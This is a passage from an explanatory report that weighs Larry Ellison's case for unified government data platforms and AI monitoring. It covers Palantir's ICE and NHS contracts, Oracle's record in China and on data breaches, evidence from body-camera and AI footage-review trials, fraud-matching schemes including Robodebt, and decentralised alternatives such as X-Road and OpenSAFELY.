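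A second Palantir system for ICE has caused a similar dispute. Investigative Case Management, which Palantir has run since 2014, stores case files and lets agents search records from other agencies, including the FBI. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir $30 million to add ImmigrationOS to it, which would help select people for arrest, track departures and manage deportations. Fortune (2026) asked Palantir and DHS about ICE's use of ELITE, and neither responded.

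In March, Palantir told EFF that it was not involved in any database for tracking protesters and knew of none. *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026) summarises a lawsuit in Maine that complicates this denial. The plaintiffs, who observed ICE operations, allege that an agent created profiles of six people in the case-management system and labelled two of them "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor". The government counts eight profiles. DHS calls the claim meritless and denies having a database of "domestic terrorists". Government lawyers argue that these were isolated incidents that departmental policy forbids. Even if the allegations are true, Palantir's denial could also be literally true, because an agent can misuse a general case file without anyone having built a protester database.

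### The British health service

In Britain the dispute is mainly about what a future government might do. In 2023 NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, gave a consortium led by Palantir a £330 million contract for the Federated Data Platform, which uses Foundry to connect hospital data. Medact warned in March, in *Concerns Regarding Palantir Technologies in NHS Data Systems* (2026), that the platform could make it easier for the Home Office and police to obtain patient records. Medact does not say this happens now, but Health Tech World noted in *NHS Palantir deal could enable Reform immigration crackdown, health bosses warned* (2026) that the party Reform UK has promised legislation to share NHS data automatically with the Home Office. Palantir replied, in Digital Health News' *Human rights group urges hospitals not to use Palantir software* (2026), that it had "no intention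 of and no means of" using the data as Medact suggested, and that doing so would be illegal and breach its contract. That reply addresses what Palantir could do under present law, but Medact fears a government that changes the law. Digital Health News also asked NHS England for comment but recorded no reply. According to Powell (2026), in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, NHS England's general position is that each local body controls its own version, the platform does not copy everything into one central database, and local bodies remove identifying details before sharing data nationally. These assurances became less credible in July, when NHS England admitted that its paperwork had not disclosed Palantir staff's access to identifiable patient data, according to Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*. Palantir had already told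 Medact that its engineers could see NHS data when the bodies controlling that data directed them to. In November the government extended the contract to March 2029 while it seeks new bids, according to the campaign group EveryDoctor's page *Palantir and the NHS*.

### Oracle's own record

The most serious allegations against Oracle concern its own software and predate the Palantir agreement. In 2021, The Intercept's *How Oracle Sells Repression in China* described dozens of company documents promoting Oracle's data analysis to Chinese police and security contractors. In slides from a 2018 conference, an Oracle engineer described how police in Liaoning province used four Oracle products for "criminal analysis and prediction". The software used hotel registrations to map networks of people, so officers could find anyone with a possible link to a suspect.

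A 2014 presentation showed Oracle's software linking a person's name or phone number to bank, travel and social media records, then to registers of drug users and entertainment workers. Daniel Sprick, a legal scholar at the University of Cologne, told The Intercept that the entertainment register was ostensibly a public-health measure covering people at risk, including sex workers, and that direct police access could undermine that aim. This is another example of the function-creep objection.

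Oracle's spokesperson, Jessica Moore, called the materials "aspirational business development ideas" and said the Liaoning slides were theoretical. She said Oracle was not selling its analytics for the uses they implied, and that doing so would conflict with its human-rights statement. Slides alone are weak evidence that police used a product, since salespeople exaggerate. But Xavier Lopez, a former senior director at Oracle, said of his own similar 2017 presentation that a Chinese provincial police force had licensed the software and used it as described. Moore said Oracle knew of no such installation.

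Moore conceded that Oracle had carried out "limited authorized transactions" with the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau from 2011 to 2019. A client list on Oracle's website described its work for police in the region as data security. The bureau was part of the system that interned Uyghurs and other minorities, and the detentions were widely known for at least a year before Oracle stopped. Oracle says it has done no business with the bureau since the bureau came under U.S. sanctions in 2019. Like Palantir, Oracle defended itself by saying it had complied with the law. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch held companies to a stricter standard, saying, "They should not have any business with the Ministry of Public Security," China's police ministry.

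Ellison criticised Google in 2018 for planning a censored Chinese search engine, calling it "pretty shocking" that the company would help Beijing watch its people. But a paper on policing with social media in Oracle's sales literature, which listed an Oracle director as co-author, included the line "A law-abiding citizen should not be afraid".

Oracle also faced a privacy case at home over its business as a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people who are often not its customers. It had advertised data on more than 300 million people. In August 2022 three plaintiffs, including a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, filed a class action in California accusing Oracle of tracking people online and offline and selling detailed profiles without their consent. Oracle agreed in July 2024 to settle the case by paying $115 million and stopping some of the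 collection, including capturing text people typed into forms on other companies' websites. It denied wrongdoing, and the case did not go to trial. Oracle had already announced that it would close its advertising business.

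## What the evidence shows on the disputed claims

Ellison and his critics disagree partly about values and partly about facts. Ellison predicts that people will behave better if cameras constantly record them. He also expects AI to catch fraud in combined government records, and he says governments have to move those records onto one platform first. Researchers and auditors have studied versions of all three claims, though rarely the version he proposes.

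### Cameras and conduct

The largest early test of police body cameras took place in Washington, DC. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock compared 1,189 officers who received cameras at random with 1,035 who did not. They estimated that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 97 fewer to 245 more, so the trial detected no effect in either direction. It also found no clear change in complaints or in arrests for disorderly conduct.

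Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, which may have hidden some of the cameras' effect. But if the cameras had restrained all officers, one would expect use of force and complaints to have fallen across the department when the cameras were introduced, and neither changed.

*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies, mostly American. Cameras reduced complaints against officers by about 17%, although people may have complained less often about the same conduct. Use of force fell by 7%, but the confidence interval runs from a 20% fall to an 8% rise. Ellison also promised that citizens would be on their best behaviour. The review's closest measure of this, assaults on officers and resistance to them, rose by 16%, though the confidence interval again includes no change. In several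 studies, most citizens interviewed could not remember whether the officer had worn a camera.

These results count against the idea that recording alone reliably improves conduct. They are a weaker test of Ellison's design, in which the officer cannot stop the recording and AI watches it live. In most of the trials, officers had some control over when to record, and an officer with that control who expects trouble can leave the camera off.

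*Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) analyzed ten trials in which departments randomly assigned whole shifts to work with or without cameras. Overall, the cameras had no effect on force. At the three sites where officers had to record every encounter from the start, force was 37% lower on camera shifts. At three others, where officers on camera shifts chose when to record, it was 71% higher. At the remaining four, officers ignored the rules on both kinds of shift, and there was no difference in force.

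This is the best evidence for taking away the off switch, but it is not conclusive. Researchers did not randomly assign sites to follow the rules, and a department that enforces a recording policy may also supervise its officers better in other ways. The Washington results also fit this explanation poorly, because officers there had to record as soon as they received a call, and Yokum and colleagues found little sign that they disobeyed. But their check counted videos per call, so it could have missed cameras that officers switched on late.

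The killing of Tyre Nichols, which Ellison himself cites, shows that continuous recording is not always enough to prevent police violence. Some of the officers involved were wearing body cameras, and a police camera on a nearby pole filmed the beating. Ellison claims that a live alarm would have prevented it.

### AI that reviews the footage

Officers have little reason to fear a recording if they expect nobody to watch it. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reported that nobody watches the vast majority of police footage. In New York, according to Vital City, even a hard-working monitor can review only a couple of thousand of the nearly five million videos that officers record each year. Several American departments have therefore tried software that reviews all their footage, which is the closest existing practice to Ellison's proposal.

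*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomised trials of AI review software in two large police departments. In one, which was under a court-supervised reform agreement, the software's reviews led to significantly less unprofessional conduct. In the other, which had no outside supervision, highly professional interactions increased. The study describes its results as "mixed but positive".

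One of the two departments was probably Aurora, Colorado. The Denver Post obtained a summary of research there which found that profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months. By then Aurora had let its $250,000 contract with the software's maker, Truleo, expire.

A smaller trial of Truleo in two Arizona departments, with just under 100 officers between them, had less clear results. According to *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, officers under AI review received more "high professionalism" ratings, but the difference could have been due to chance. Use of force fell significantly in one department. Some analyses combining both departments also showed a fall, but it did not hold up reliably after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

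The professionalism ratings came from Truleo itself. Officers who learned what the software rewards could improve their scores without treating people much better, so the fall in use of force is more persuasive than the ratings, though less certain. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing of the software's claimed benefits.

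All these trials concern review after the event, which gives supervisors time to check the software's results. Ellison's alarm would give them much less. The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* reports that AI models classified New York police stops with about 72% to 91% accuracy. The analysis also found evidence of stops that officers had under-reported, so imperfect software can still expose misconduct.

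The trials support a modest version of Ellison's claim about police, that officers may behave more professionally when they know software will review their footage. None of the trials tested how constant recording affects people going about their lives, so they are not evidence for his claim about the public.

### Finding fraud in joined records

Britain's National Fraud Initiative is evidence in Ellison's favour. It compares payroll, pension, benefit and council-tax records from more than 1,100 organisations to find contradictions, such as a pension still being paid to someone who has died. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *National Fraud Initiative Report 2022* attributes £510.1 million in "outcomes" to the programme over the two years to March 2024, compared with £3.2 million in fee income.

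Most of that sum is an estimate. England accounted for £477.5 million, of which £384.6 million was the estimated value of fraud prevented. Investigators found £73 million in actual overpayments, and public bodies were recovering £67.4 million of it. Scotland's latest results are similar. Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026) puts the total at £21.7 million, including £6 million in actual overpayments and additional income. Even the smaller figures suggest the programme is good value, although the fees do not include the time local staff spend checking matches.

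The share of matches that prove correct varies widely. In Cheshire West and Chester, a pilot compared council-tax records with death registrations and produced 456 matches. Staff cleared 428, found 16 errors and two frauds, and had ten left to investigate. In the London borough of Barnet, staff investigated 340 matches between housing-benefit and student-loan records and found undeclared income in all of them.

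Such differences depend partly on how common fraud is among the people a government searches. Suppose it checks 50 million people and 250,000 of them, or 0.5%, are committing fraud. Its software catches 90% of those, or 225,000 people. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 49.75 million honest people, or 497,500. About 69% of the people it flags have not committed fraud.

The table compares that search with one that uses better software and one that covers a smaller group where fraud is common. The software catches 90% of fraudsters in each case.

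| People searched | Share committing fraud | Honest people wrongly flagged | Fraudsters flagged | Honest share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.5% | 497,500 (1%) | 225,000 | 69% |
| 50 million | 0.5% | 49,750 (0.1%) | 225,000 | 18% |
| 1 million | 20% | 8,000 (1%) | 180,000 | 4% |

The figures are invented, but any search of a whole population for something rare will produce many false alarms unless the software is extremely accurate. Ellison wants governments to be able to use their data to answer any question, which would include such searches. A narrow comparison chosen because fraud is likely, like Barnet's, can do much better.

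False alarms do less damage if officials treat them as leads. Under the National Fraud Initiative's rules, nobody may assume fraud until an investigation is complete. Michigan's unemployment agency gave its software far more authority. From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and sent claimants questionnaires, some of them to online accounts that people no longer checked. It could treat a failure to reply as proof of fraud, for which the penalty was four times the overpayment.

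The agency later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that MiDAS made on its own and reversed 85% of them. It also reversed 44% of about 22,600 more in which staff had played some part, so human involvement was not much of a safeguard. The failure rate was this high because the system's rules turned unanswered letters into findings of guilt, not because of ordinary statistical error.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a closer parallel to Ellison's proposal because it combined data from two government agencies. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared that figure with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported to the welfare agency. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The government could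 therefore accuse that person of hiding income while on benefits, even though both agencies' records were correct.

In 2021 an Australian federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

Fortnightly payroll records would have prevented the averaging mistake, which supports the case for better data and, in part, Ellison's position. But more data would not have fixed the decision to make people disprove a debt that the government had not established. Neither scheme used a modern AI model. Such a model might detect that someone's work was seasonal, but it could equally make a false accusation more convincing by writing a fluent explanation for it.

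### Whether the data has to move

Governments can already check for fraud across departments without a unified national database. *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026), a US Treasury announcement, describes a service that lets agencies check payments against selected sources such as death and company records. The Treasury screened 2.3 billion records in the 2026 financial year and reported that $175 million paid to dead people was returned.

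Since 2001, Estonia has used a more general alternative to a single platform, called X-Road, which lets public bodies exchange records while each keeps its own database. If a benefits official needs to confirm an address, the benefits agency's server sends a signed and encrypted request to the population register's server. That server checks that the agency has permission, then returns the address. Both sides log the exchange, and for many records, Estonians can look up online which bodies have consulted their data.

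An AI assistant could use the same channels and would receive only the records its user was entitled to see. X-Road is less suited to questions about a whole population, such as whether a drug is linked to a rare illness. Answering them through millions of separate requests would be slow, and an agency that stored all the replies would have created another central database.

OpenSAFELY, which researchers at Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine helped create in 2020, handles that kind of question for English health records. The records stay in the data centres of the two companies that supply most family doctors' software. Researchers write their analysis using dummy data and send the code to those data centres, where it runs on the real records. Staff check the results for anything that might identify a patient before releasing them, and a public log records every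 analysis. One of the first studies, which Williamson and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020, covered 17 million adults and 10,926 deaths linked to COVID-19.

OpenSAFELY shows that medical research on a national scale can be done without giving researchers a copy of everyone's records. But it still depended on organised records. The two companies already held very large collections, which the project had to link to hospital and death records. Because OpenSAFELY produces statistics, a doctor could not use it to look up an unconscious patient's allergies, a task better suited to X-Road's method.

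Fraud matching is harder without pooling some data, because investigators do not know in advance whose records conflict. The National Fraud Initiative asks public bodies to submit only particular datasets for matching, whereas Ellison plans to move everything. Audit Scotland says private companies can now search even this limited pool to check applications for their services. Concern about that sharing discouraged so many Scottish housing associations from joining a voluntary pilot that it could not go ahead.

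Ellison is right that many of the uses he describes require governments to connect their records, but existing systems contradict his claim that governments have to move all those records to one place.

### Breaches and the security of a single platform

A central platform could be easier to secure than thousands of neglected databases, because one well-funded team could update it and watch for intruders, but a successful attacker could reach far more data from one place. Recent breaches show how attackers get in, but not which effect is larger, because none involved a national database of the kind Ellison wants.

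On 30 December 2024, the US Treasury disclosed that hackers had stolen a key belonging to BeyondTrust, a supplier of remote technical support software, and used it to reach employees' computers and unclassified documents. The Treasury blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, and China denied involvement. The department's own defences mattered less than those of a supplier with privileged access. A unified national platform run with outside companies would also have suppliers with that kind of access.

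Oracle had three security incidents in 2025. In March a hacker offered for sale what he said were six million records from Oracle Cloud's login systems. Oracle replied that there had been "no breach of Oracle Cloud", but several customers told the news site BleepingComputer that samples of the data were genuine. In April Oracle wrote to customers that a hacker had taken usernames from "two obsolete servers" that had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. It said the passwords on them were encrypted or hashed (scrambled to make them hard to recover), and that the hacker had not reached any customer's cloud environment or data.

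The security researcher Kevin Beaumont accused Oracle of wordplay, because it had renamed its older cloud service "Oracle Classic" and could therefore deny a breach of "Oracle Cloud". If Oracle's account is right, the incident is weak evidence about the security of OCI, where Palantir's software runs. It still raises doubts about how quickly and plainly Oracle would tell a government about a breach.

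The breach at Oracle Health exposed patients' records. Oracle told hospitals that someone had used stolen customer credentials to enter old Cerner servers after 22 January 2025, and that it had discovered the intrusion around 20 February. Oracle had not yet moved the data on those servers to its cloud. Ellison could fairly cite this as a reason to retire old systems, but moving a country's records would take years, and both the old and new copies would need protection during that time.

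In the autumn, the extortion group Clop exploited a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which organisations use for finance, purchasing and staff records. Oracle first said the attackers might have used weaknesses it had fixed in July. On 4 October it issued an emergency patch for a previously unknown flaw, which attackers had been exploiting since at least August. The University of Phoenix later reported that the theft of its data affected about 3.5 million people.

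The victims of that attack kept their data in separate systems, but one flaw exposed them all because they ran the same software. Estonia also keeps government data in separate databases, and in 2021 a hacker exploited a weakness in a government service to download more than 286,000 identity photographs. The separation limited what he could take, because he could not use the service to reach the same people's medical or tax records. A single platform would need equally effective internal barriers, and its operators would have to maintain them while giving AI models access to all the data behind them.
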